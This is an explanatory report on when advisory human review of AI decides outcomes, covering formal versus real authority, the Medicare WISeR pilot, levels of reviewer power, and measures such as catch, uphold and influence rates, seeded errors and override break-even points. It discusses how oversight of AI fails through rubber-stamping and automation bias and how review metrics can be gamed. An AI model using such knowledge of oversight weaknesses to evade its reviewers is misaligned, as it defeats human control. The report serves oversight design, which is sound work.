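# When advisory human review of AI decides the outcome and when it is ignored

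## What advisory review is, and why formal and real authority come apart

In advisory review, a person or panel examines a decision or a proposed decision, but their conclusion does not formally bind whoever decides. Courts, ministries and companies all consult people whose advice they may ignore. AI has created more occasions for review, since people now examine what a model has written or recommended, whether a company should release a new system, and the rules under which that system operates. Some of these reviewers are formally advisers, while others have formal authority to decide but in practice just approve what is put in front of them. A reviewer's title is therefore poor evidence of how much their judgement changes the outcome, which anyone setting up or assessing a review needs to know.

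Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, has run a pipeline of this kind in six states since January 2026, in a pilot called WISeR. A doctor who wants to know in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, such as an implanted nerve stimulator, sends a request to a private company. The company's software and staff check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. Before the company can refuse a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must examine it and confirm that it fails those rules. The company then issues the determination. These steps come from the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS does not require a clinician to confirm approvals in the same way.

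The clinician here is the reviewer, the person or panel that judges a model's output, a deployment or a policy before or after it takes effect. The company is the decision-maker, which has the final formal authority. In other cases, the decision-maker may be a judge, an agency, a user or an automated rule. In this report, "override" means that a person rejects a model's output, and "overrule" means that a decision-maker acts against a reviewer's judgement. If the software points to a refusal and the clinician finds that the request meets the rules, the clinician overrides the model. If the company then refused the request anyway, it would overrule the clinician.

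The clinician has formal authority to stop any medical refusal but may not do so in practice. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records of the pilot, points to research in which AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. The company also has a financial stake in refusals, since it is paid a share of the spending they avert. It is also unclear how much authority the agency keeps. CMS says the pilot leaves coverage and appeal policies unchanged, but Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, concluded that the launch notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies.

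### Titles that mislead

An adviser can end up making the decision. The clearest case involves no AI. In 2010 the British government used a two-step procedure to decide whether sick and disabled people could work. A health professional from the contractor Atos examined the claimant and wrote a report. An official at the state employment office, called a Decision Maker, was then supposed to weigh that report against the claimant's own questionnaire and any letters from the claimant's doctors. The report was advice, and Atos's guidance to its staff described it that way. But Harrington (2010), in *An Independent Review of the Work Capability Assessment*, found that the officials typically just signed it. They had little time for each case and little confidence to challenge a medical opinion. One of them told the review, "I don't know enough about it to overrule what they're saying."

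The health professionals, meanwhile, believed the officials were deciding. Harrington called the result a "decision gap", in which each side thought the other was responsible for the outcome, so possibly nobody took responsibility.

People may follow advice out of ignorance or because they fear being blamed for a mistake. An official who departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has to answer for it alone, while one who followed it can cite the recommendation in their defence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists this fear among the reasons people don't change a system's output even when they have the power to.

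With AI, the more common worry is the opposite mislabelling, where the person called the decision-maker signs what the model proposed. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Counsellors had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Durham, England, police officers still made the decision on a suspect's custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the risk score from a tool called HART. Australian welfare staff had a formal duty to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices sent. EDPS draws a sensible working rule from cases like these. Where staff rely heavily on a system's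 recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and design its safeguards accordingly.

### Why the informed party gets followed

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard economic account of this gap, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. It attributes the gap to differences in what people know.

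In their model a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look identical at the start. At least one would be a disaster. The superior can learn what every project is worth, with probability E, and the subordinate can do the same, with probability e; a higher probability costs either of them more effort. A superior who has learned the facts picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate has learned them, he recommends his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between zero and one and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

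E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers the cases in which he has real authority. She could reject his proposal, but if she chose blindly herself, she might pick the disastrous option, and approving his proposal gives her αB, which is better than nothing. In this model, rubber-stamping is her best response when she is uninformed, and urging her to be more independent would not help unless she also learned more.

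How much she chooses to learn depends on the same quantities. She adds effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − αe) × B, so she checks less when the subordinate is well informed and when she trusts him, and the adviser with the best record gets the least scrutiny. Overload also reduces checking, because each additional case makes attention harder to spare. A manager responsible for too many things therefore gives up control of most of them without deciding to. Urgency reduces checking too. Aghion and Tirole show that with a short enough deadline, or enough trust, the superior does best to approve without looking.

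But more checking by the superior reduces the subordinate's effort, which rises with (1 − E), the chance that the superior will not be in a position to overrule him. A reviewer has less reason to study a case if he expects a well-informed decision-maker to disregard his advice.

The uninformed superior can still refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate shows that it is not one of the harmful ones, provided he can easily prove facts to her. Aghion and Tirole mention this only in a footnote, but it may be the most practical point in the article for designing a review, because it lets a decision-maker who cannot judge the answer insist on evidence that rules out the worst errors.

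*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument to AI, arguing that a system can gain real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep formal sign-off. The part of the theory about information does seem to apply to AI. The part about effort applies less well, because overruling a deployed model does not make its later work worse. It does apply to human reviewers, who may put in less effort if they are overruled.

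The account also fits what happened when the British officials gained information that did not come from the contractor. In pilot schemes, the employment office had them telephone claimants, explain decisions and ask for further evidence. The formal rules did not change, but Harrington reports that the officials grew more confident and their decisions improved. This evidence is only suggestive, because the department ran the trials itself and combined several changes at once.

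### Five levels of formal authority

The terms "advisory" and "final" are too coarse to describe the authority a rule gives a reviewer. Five levels, from weakest to strongest, cover most arrangements. They differ in what happens when the reviewer and the decision-maker disagree, and in what happens to the case if the reviewer doesn't answer in time (the default on silence).

| Level | If they disagree | If the reviewer is silent |
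|---|---|---|
| Comment | The decision-maker goes ahead and owes no reply. | The case goes ahead. |
| Advice that must be answered | The decision-maker may go ahead, but must reply to the advice. | There is nothing to answer, and the case goes ahead at the deadline. |
| Advice that stands unless overruled with reasons | The reviewer's judgement takes effect unless the decision-maker overrules it and explains why in writing. | There is no advice to stand. The decision-maker decides alone, unless the rule makes the case wait. |
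| Veto | The proposal fails, but the reviewer cannot put another in its place. | The proposal takes effect if the reviewer had only a window for objecting. It waits if it needed the reviewer's approval. |
| Sole decision | The reviewer's answer is the outcome. Others can at most appeal. | Nothing happens, unless a rule lets the model's output through. |

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, which puts the group at the lowest level of authority.

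The step from the second level to the third is probably the largest on the ladder, because it changes who has to act. At the second level, a decision-maker who disagrees with the reviewer writes a reply and carries on, whereas at the third, the reviewer's judgement stands unless the decision-maker acts. A machine's advice can shift in the same way. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that use identical software. In the first, staff may question the system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the second, the recommendations are default assignments and staff must justify any departure.

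A veto, more than any other level, needs a clear rule for what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If proposals go ahead unless she objects by a deadline, an overloaded reviewer loses authority over each case when its deadline passes. If proposals need her approval, they pile up, and the backlog creates pressure to approve without reading. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without permission and the superior may stop the project later, at some loss. She then intervenes only when letting the project run would cause a greater loss than stopping it, so a veto over a system already in use is weaker than the same veto before launch.

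One reviewer can have different levels of authority over different actions. The Medicare clinician has something like a veto over medical refusals but no prescribed power over approvals. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, calls for the authority to propose, approve, stop and escalate to be assigned separately.

All of this describes only formal authority. The British health professionals were formally near the bottom of the ladder, but in practice their authority was close to that of reviewers at the top. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* requires that, for an approval to be substantive, the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate.

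### Necessary to the decision, or able to correct it

A person can be necessary to a decision without contributing anything to it. To explain how, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles in a running AI system by their causal function. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process produces no output unless that person acts. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A required approval is a gate, and a limited time in which to object is a switch.

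A gate can be present without oversight because the process requires only the act of approval. A mandatory click on "approve" holds everything up until someone clicks, and then everything proceeds, whether or not anybody read the case. Oversight, as Baum and Laux define it, also requires that the person be prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the distinction for a study of people overseeing AI agents, concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

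Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always a corrective role. In their view, one person can both keep the work moving and oversee it, but doing the first does not by itself make someone an overseer. A clinician who reads every file and refuses to sign the bad ones is surely guarding against something, and so can hold both roles. Combining them is awkward, though, because someone who must act to keep the work moving knows it well but loses distance from it. Users of AI agents are in this position whenever an agent asks permission for its next step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Where nobody else can take the overseeing role, Baum and Laux suggest a second, independent reviewer who looks at patterns across cases, or a design that shows the first reviewer where an independent benchmark differs.

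Being a switch does not guarantee real authority either. A person who audits logs once a week can change how the system treats later cases, but cannot correct a decision that has already taken effect. Reviewers can also lose their independence after using a system for a long time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who oversees an early-warning system and whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions. They propose asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. If not, the reviewer lacks the separate information that real authority depends on in Aghion and Tirole's account. The reviewer is less likely to notice this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it missed, because it came from a machine.

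### Rubber-stamping, overruling and deference

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an assessment that could have led to a different answer. Reviewers can rubber-stamp a model's output, and decision-makers can rubber-stamp a reviewer's advice. A decision-maker overrules a reviewer by acting against the reviewer's judgement, and defers to a reviewer by following that judgement while free not to.

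Deference and rubber-stamping can overlap, and both appear in the record as approval. Aghion and Tirole nonetheless distinguish a superior who approves a proposal because she knows nothing about it from one who knows enough to overrule it and would prefer another option, but approves it because the matter is minor. The second superior is building a reputation for intervening only when the matter is important, which encourages her subordinates to keep looking for good projects. This works only if she deals with people repeatedly. In a single encounter, an informed superior would choose the option she prefers.

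Overrulings are easier to see, but a low count is also ambiguous. Subordinates may not make proposals they expect to be rejected, so a superior with a lot of real authority can have almost no overrulings.

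## Measuring how much a reviewer's judgement changes the outcome

A count of overrulings is ambiguous, so measuring a reviewer's authority requires another figure. The easiest to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the reviewer's judgement. It is a poor guide because nearly all cases in most review work are uncontroversial, and the reviewer and decision-maker would agree on them anyway. Better figures are scarce. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models and found that researchers rarely measure how often reviewers override a deployed model. They also found no existing instrument for testing whether review meaningfully alters outputs.

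### Agreement, catch and uphold rates

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them faulty. A reviewer examines all 10,000 and objects to 300, of which 150 are faulty. The decision-maker upholds 40% of the objections, at the same rate for faulty and sound outputs, and releases all the other outputs.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects, decision-maker stops the output | 60 | 60 | 120 |
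| Reviewer objects, decision-maker releases it anyway | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Reviewer does not object, decision-maker releases it | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The final decision matched the reviewer's judgement in 9,820 of 10,000 cases (9,700 approvals and 120 objections), an agreement rate of 98.2%. Yet the decision-maker overruled 180 of the 300 objections, or 60%, and released 140 of the 200 faulty outputs.

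The agreement rate is high because the reviewer seldom objects:

agreement rate = 1 − objection rate × (1 − uphold rate) = 1 − 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.982.

The uphold rate is the share of objections that the final decision follows. If a reviewer objects to only 3% of outputs, the reviewer and the final decision would still agree 97% of the time even if the decision-maker ignored every objection.

To find out how many faults the review stops, we also need the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs to which the reviewer objects. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. The process stops a fault only if the reviewer objects and the decision-maker then upholds the objection, so the two rates multiply:

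effective catch rate = catch rate × uphold rate = 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

That is 60 faults out of 200. Strictly, the uphold rate in this formula is the rate for objections to faulty outputs, which in the example equals the overall rate. If the decision-maker instead upheld 70% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, he would still uphold 120 in total and the agreement rate would still be 98.2%, but he would stop 105 faults instead of 60.

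Splitting the result into two rates also shows where to direct effort. The same decision-maker would stop only 80 faults even with a perfect reviewer. Upholding everything the existing reviewer flagged would stop 150 faults, but also 150 sound outputs.

If she were replaced by someone who objected to 300 outputs at random, he would catch about 6 faults, since 2% of outputs are faulty, and the decision-maker would stop two or three of them. His agreement rate would still be 98.2% and his uphold rate would still be 40%, but his catch rate would be 3%, compared with her 75%.

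A catch rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every fault. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screening decision, in which a threat is present or absent and the screener does or does not raise the alarm. In the example, the careful reviewer objects to 150 of 9,800 sound outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The random reviewer's false-alarm rate is 3%, the same as his catch rate, as we should expect from anyone who cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

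Many reviewers see only the cases that a program sends them, so the effective catch rate also depends on the share of faulty outputs that reach them. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight configurations of one OpenAI model to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. The same rule, which referred outputs with a low confidence score for human review, flagged 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another, although all eight were about equally accurate. If only half of the faulty outputs in the worked example reached the reviewer, the effective catch rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.15.

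### Influence: the same case with the opposite advice

Even the uphold rate can overstate a reviewer's authority. The decision-maker may read the outputs himself and might have stopped the same 120 outputs without her. South Korean judges usually reach the verdict their advisory juries recommend, but they have heard the same evidence and might have reached it anyway.

What we want to know is how much the probability of the final action changes when the reviewer's view flips and the case stays the same. Call this the reviewer's influence:

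influence = P(stop, if the reviewer objects) − P(stop, if the reviewer approves), for the same case.

A value of 0 means that the reviewer's opinion makes no difference to the outcome, and a value of 1 means that it decides the outcome. We can't observe the same case under two different opinions, but we can estimate the average value across cases if the reviewer's opinion varies for reasons unrelated to the case.

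Researchers in a laboratory can assign the opinion an adviser gives. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers argued for whichever answer they were assigned, true or false. An organisation shouldn't invent objections to real cases, but it has two practical substitutes.

One is to assign cases at random to strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each receive 5,000 outputs. The strict one objects to 6% and the lenient one to 2%, and the decision-maker ends up stopping 2.4% of the strict reviewer's outputs and 0.8% of the lenient one's. Random assignment makes the two piles alike apart from chance, so the gap in final outcomes comes from the reviewers. Dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in objections gives

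influence = (2.4 − 0.8) / (6 − 2) = 0.40,

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.50. This is the influence of an objection in the cases where the two reviewers would disagree, so it may not apply to obvious faults that both would catch. The method also assumes that the strict reviewer would object to anything the lenient one objects to, and that the reviewers affect the outcome only through their verdicts. If the strict reviewer also writes more persuasive notes, the estimate mixes the two effects.

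The other substitute is to have the reviewer record an opinion on every case but hide it from the decision-maker in a random sample. Suppose the organisation hides half of the 300 objections, and the decision-maker stops 40% of the outputs when he sees the objection and 24% when he doesn't. He would have stopped 24% anyway, so the objection accounts for the other 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 26 points. If the organisation hid only a tenth of the objections, the comparison group would have 30 cases and the interval would include zero.

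This design compares what happens after an objection with what happens when the decision-maker sees no opinion, whereas influence as defined above compares an objection with an approval. The two results are the same only if the decision-maker treats a missing opinion as approval. To measure the full difference, the organisation should also withhold a random sample of approvals and check whether the decision-maker stops more of those outputs than he does when he sees the approval.

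*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a similar comparison. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of three groups, which talked to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody. Participants then split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they split the money. Asking decision-makers how much they value a reviewer therefore doesn't measure how much the reviewer influences their decisions.

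Withholding a reviewer's objection is risky when the AI's output could hurt someone. It is safer to record the decision-maker's provisional decision, show him the reviewer's opinion, and let only his final decision take effect. He still sees every objection in time to act on it, and the record contains his view before and after the advice.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists have long used this before-and-after design in experiments they call the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the judge moves:

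weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

The weight of advice is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A student who first guessed 1905, saw an adviser's guess of 1830 and settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's date, a weight of 0.27. This was also the average weight in his first experiment. The students earned a bonus for accuracy and would have done best with an average weight of about 0.44.

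Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from more than 17,000 people and found that advice received an average weight of 0.39. Two equally good, independent estimates would each deserve a weight of 0.5, so people generally discount advice in favour of their own first view. Yaniv attributes this to people having access to the reasons behind their own opinion but not the adviser's.

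He also found that students who knew more history gave advice less weight than the others did (0.20 against 0.33). In a second experiment, the better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate but only 0.17 to advice far from it. Expert decision-makers may therefore give the least weight to objections furthest from their own view, which would be a problem for a reviewer whose job is to catch serious mistakes.

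A higher weight is not always better. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.48 when an adviser's description suggested high quality and 0.32 when it suggested low quality, but such descriptions can be wrong. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit, since too much trust can do great harm outside the laboratory. Discounting also did little harm in Yaniv's first experiment. Advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45, and raising the weight by 0.17 in every answer would have reduced the remaining error by only a few per cent. It makes sense to find out how accurate a reviewer is before trying to raise her weight.

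An average weight can also mislead, because a weight of 0.4 could come from a decision-maker who always moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or from one who adopts four recommendations in ten and ignores the rest. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed over 100,000 observations, first classifying each by whether the person declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

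When the decision is simply to approve or refuse, compromise is impossible, so the equivalent measure is a switching rate, which is how often the decision-maker adopts the reviewer's verdict after provisionally deciding the other way. In an organisation, recording a first view may itself lower either measure, because an official who has entered a provisional decision in a file may feel committed to it. Yaniv notes that pressure to justify a decision or save face was largely absent from his experiments.

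Weight of advice works best for quantities, such as a risk score or the length of a delay, but even then advisers can exaggerate to make up for being discounted. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows how much the decision-maker will discount her advice. Suppose he plans 10 days of testing, she wants 20, and he gives her advice a weight of one half, moving halfway from his plan to her recommendation. If she asks for 30 days, he settles on 20. The measured weight is only 0.5, although she got the 20 days she wanted.

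In the same model, a second source of advice reduces the weight of the first. If the decision-maker trusts himself and the reviewer equally, the reviewer's advice has a weight of one half, which falls to one third if he also consults an AI assistant he trusts as much. Anyone measuring a reviewer's weight should therefore record what other advice the decision-maker saw.

### Seeded errors

To compute a catch rate, you need to know how many faults there were, including those everybody missed. Rechecking approved outputs is slow. In the worked example, the 50 missed faults lie among 9,700 approvals, so an auditor who rechecked 500 approvals at random would expect to find two or three. Using a second model as the answer key is risky, because models can share mistakes. For 191 of the questions, all eight of Yorke's configurations gave the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label.

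Seeding errors avoids this difficulty. Someone places known faults among real cases to test whether reviewers notice them. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Usually 1% to 4% of bag images contain one. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. The system records the response and immediately shows whether the threat was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

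An organisation could do the same with a wrong dose in a drafted medical letter or a security hole in generated code, provided it removes the fault before anyone acts on the output. It could also let the planted fault reach the decision-maker and remove it only after the final decision. The share of planted faults that those decisions would have stopped is the effective catch rate, so the organisation doesn't need to estimate the catch and uphold rates separately.

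Seeding more errors gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 100, the estimate is 14%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 22%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 500, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 11% to 17%. If a reviewer who caught 14 of 100 then catches 24 of another 100 after training, the 10-point gain could still be due to chance. These intervals assume that the seeded errors are a fair sample of the kinds that matter and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

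Comparing reviewers is also difficult because one may happen to receive easier planted cases than another. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined this problem using about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average screener caught fewer than 90% of them. When nearly all screeners catch nearly all the images, their scores barely differ and their ranking depends on chance.

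They consider a reliability of 0.7 adequate for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. The standard formula they tested, which predicts how reliability grows with test length, implies that a test needs about 170 images to reach 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. A reviewer's score on 20 seeded errors mostly reflects luck, so it is a poor basis for discipline.

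Scores on planted images also predicted how screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that the method is valid, but the method depends on the planted images being realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged 34% to contain a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the artefacts can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

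Planted faults may also be easier to catch than a model's own faults because a model's mistakes tend to look plausible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own faults by her miss rate on faults from elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer misses 25% of planted faults, but a thorough audit shows that she misses 50% of the model's own. The ratio is 2, and the relevant catch rate is 50% rather than 75%. With an uphold rate of 40%, the effective catch rate drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Ghanem also recommends keeping test faults confidential and rotating them.

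Seeding may also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur and planted faults make faults less rare. The rate may fall again if the seeding stops. A continuous programme can, however, show when attention fails during a shift, which a single test at the start would miss. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport screening, describes a study in which detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high.

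### Review time, direction of disagreement and appeals

Review time is most useful for identifying outputs that were not properly reviewed, since nobody can assess a thousand words in five seconds. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the output open while doing something else. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and the override rate with the model's measured error rate. The second comparison gives an upper limit on the share of faults the reviewer catches. If 2% of outputs are faulty and she objects to 0.1% of all outputs, she has caught at most one fault in twenty.

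It also matters which objections succeed. Suppose a company's reviewers raise 300 objections, 120 asking for small corrections and 180 asking it to halt a release. An uphold rate of 40% could mean that the company accepted every correction and refused every halt. Which way reviewers disagree matters most where the decision-maker gains from one answer, as the company does in the Medicare pilot. An assessor there should count how often clinicians turn a proposed refusal into an approval. If they almost never do, the assessor needs independent evidence that the software's refusals are sound.

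If appeal bodies, which are outside the process, reverse decisions more often when the decision-maker overruled the reviewer than when he followed her advice, the reviewer was probably right more often than the decision-maker thought. But the cases that reach appeal are a skewed sample, because patients are more likely to contest a wrongful refusal than a wrongful approval, and many people with good grounds never appeal. An assessor can partly correct for this by having the same appeal body examine a random sample of uncontested decisions.

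Once careers or budgets depend on any of these figures, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving the review.

| Measure | How people can game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The reviewer objects only when she expects the decision-maker to agree. | A low catch rate on seeded errors |
| Catch rate | The reviewer objects to nearly everything, or learns to recognise the plants. | The false-alarm rate, and new kinds of planted fault |
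| Uphold rate | The decision-maker accepts trivial objections and rejects serious ones. | Separate uphold rates by seriousness |
| Influence | Managers send sensitive cases to a chosen reviewer despite the random assignment. | Differences between reviewers in the types of case they receive |
| Weight of advice | The decision-maker records a first view he doesn't hold, then "moves" to the reviewer's. | First views that differ from his usual decisions when he has no adviser |
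| Review time | The reviewer leaves the case open without reading it. | No link between time spent and seeded errors caught |
| Reversals on appeal | The organisation makes appeals difficult, or settles the strong ones early. | Counts of withdrawn and settled appeals |

People can also improve almost any of these rates by changing which cases count. Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, and the main configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. A review team that left "disputed" or "escalated" cases out of its statistics would get a similar improvement but lose the cases in which the reviewer's authority was most in doubt. The organisation should therefore settle the list of cases before anyone knows the outcomes, and report every exclusion.

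## Deciding whether the reviewer should be able to override the model

A reviewer with a lot of influence can make the results worse, because she may replace some of the model's correct answers with wrong ones as well as catching some of its mistakes. Before giving a reviewer more influence, a designer has to consider whether her overrides would do more good than harm. That depends on how often she is right when she and the model disagree.

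### The break-even point for an override

When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a claim meets the rules, the reviewer's power to override the model matters only if they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, letting her answer prevail helps only if she is right in more than half of the disagreements.

Suppose the reviewer is right in 80% of cases and the model in 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning that she is no more likely to err when the model has erred. In 100 cases we would expect:

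- reviewer right, model wrong: 100 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 8 cases
- reviewer wrong, model right: 100 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 18 cases

If a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 80, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 cases and the reviewer is right in 8 of those, or 31%. If her answer always prevails, she has in effect replaced the model, and accuracy falls from 90% to her own 80%. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, but her bad overrides still outnumber her good ones by ten in every hundred cases.

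But she doesn't have to override the model every time she disagrees. Suppose she overrides it only in the six cases where she feels sure, and is right in five. Accuracy then rises to 94%, which neither she nor the model could reach alone. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve on it if she can tell when she knows better. Much of the dispute about human oversight is over whether people can tell.

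An organisation can test a reviewer's overrides before giving her the power to make them. She works through past cases with known correct answers, sees the model's output for each, and records whether she would override it. About 50 disagreements are usually enough to distinguish a reviewer who is right in 31% of them from one who is right in half. At the rates above, it takes about 200 cases to get 50 disagreements.

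### A power only to block

Mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Suppose a model decides which outputs to release, and the reviewer can block outputs the model would release but can't release those it would block. Suppose also that the accuracies are the same as before and apply equally to harmful and harmless outputs.

If half of 10,000 outputs are harmful, the model wrongly releases 500 of them, and the reviewer blocks 400 of those. The model also correctly releases 4,500 harmless outputs, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 900 of them. She therefore blocks 2.25 harmless outputs for every harmful one she stops. Even though she is less accurate than the model, her veto is worthwhile if releasing a harmful output is more than 2.25 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

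Now suppose that only 2% of outputs are harmful. The model releases 20 harmful outputs and she blocks 16, but she also blocks 1,764 of the 8,820 harmless outputs that the model releases. The veto now breaks even only when a missed harm costs about 110 times as much as a wrong block. In general,

break-even cost ratio = (1 − h) / h × m(1 − r) / (r(1 − m)),

where h is the share of outputs that are harmful, m is the model's accuracy and r is the reviewer's.

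A ratio of 110 is sometimes acceptable. It is surely worth delaying 110 letters to prevent one fatal dose, but it is not worth blocking 110 legitimate benefit payments to stop one small overpayment. The ratio falls quickly if the reviewer raises fewer false alarms. In the table, her catch rate stays at 80% while the share of harmless outputs she objects to varies.

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Break-even ratio if she objects to 20% of harmless outputs | Break-even ratio if she objects to 1% |
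|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 110 | 5.5 |

Where harm is rare, then, a reviewer with a veto needs above all to leave harmless outputs alone.

The calculation treats every block as final and all harms as equally serious, and it ignores the reviewer's time. If a block only sends the output for a second look, a wrong block does much less damage and the veto is easier to justify. The calculation also assumes that her errors are independent of the model's within each group of outputs. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because a reviewer who sees the model's answer may adopt its mistakes. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when the model gave its standard output. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses,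 they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80%. If the reviewer in the example caught only 30% of the harms that the model missed, she would stop 6 harms instead of 16, and the break-even ratio would rise from 110 to 294.

### What happened when people overrode earlier algorithms

Research from before 2025 mostly found that when an algorithm was the better judge, people who could overrule it did worse than the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI to either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did 0.54 worse than the AI where the AI was better alone, and 0.46 better than the people where the people were better alone. People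 made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results apply fairly directly to reviewers who can override the model.

In one set of experiments in that review, human judgement lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, although the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

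Laboratory participants may have little at stake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied working judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested and recommended release or detention, but the judges could override it.

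Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Releasing more people produces more misconduct, so a simple comparison would be unfair to a judge who thinks that more people should go free. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

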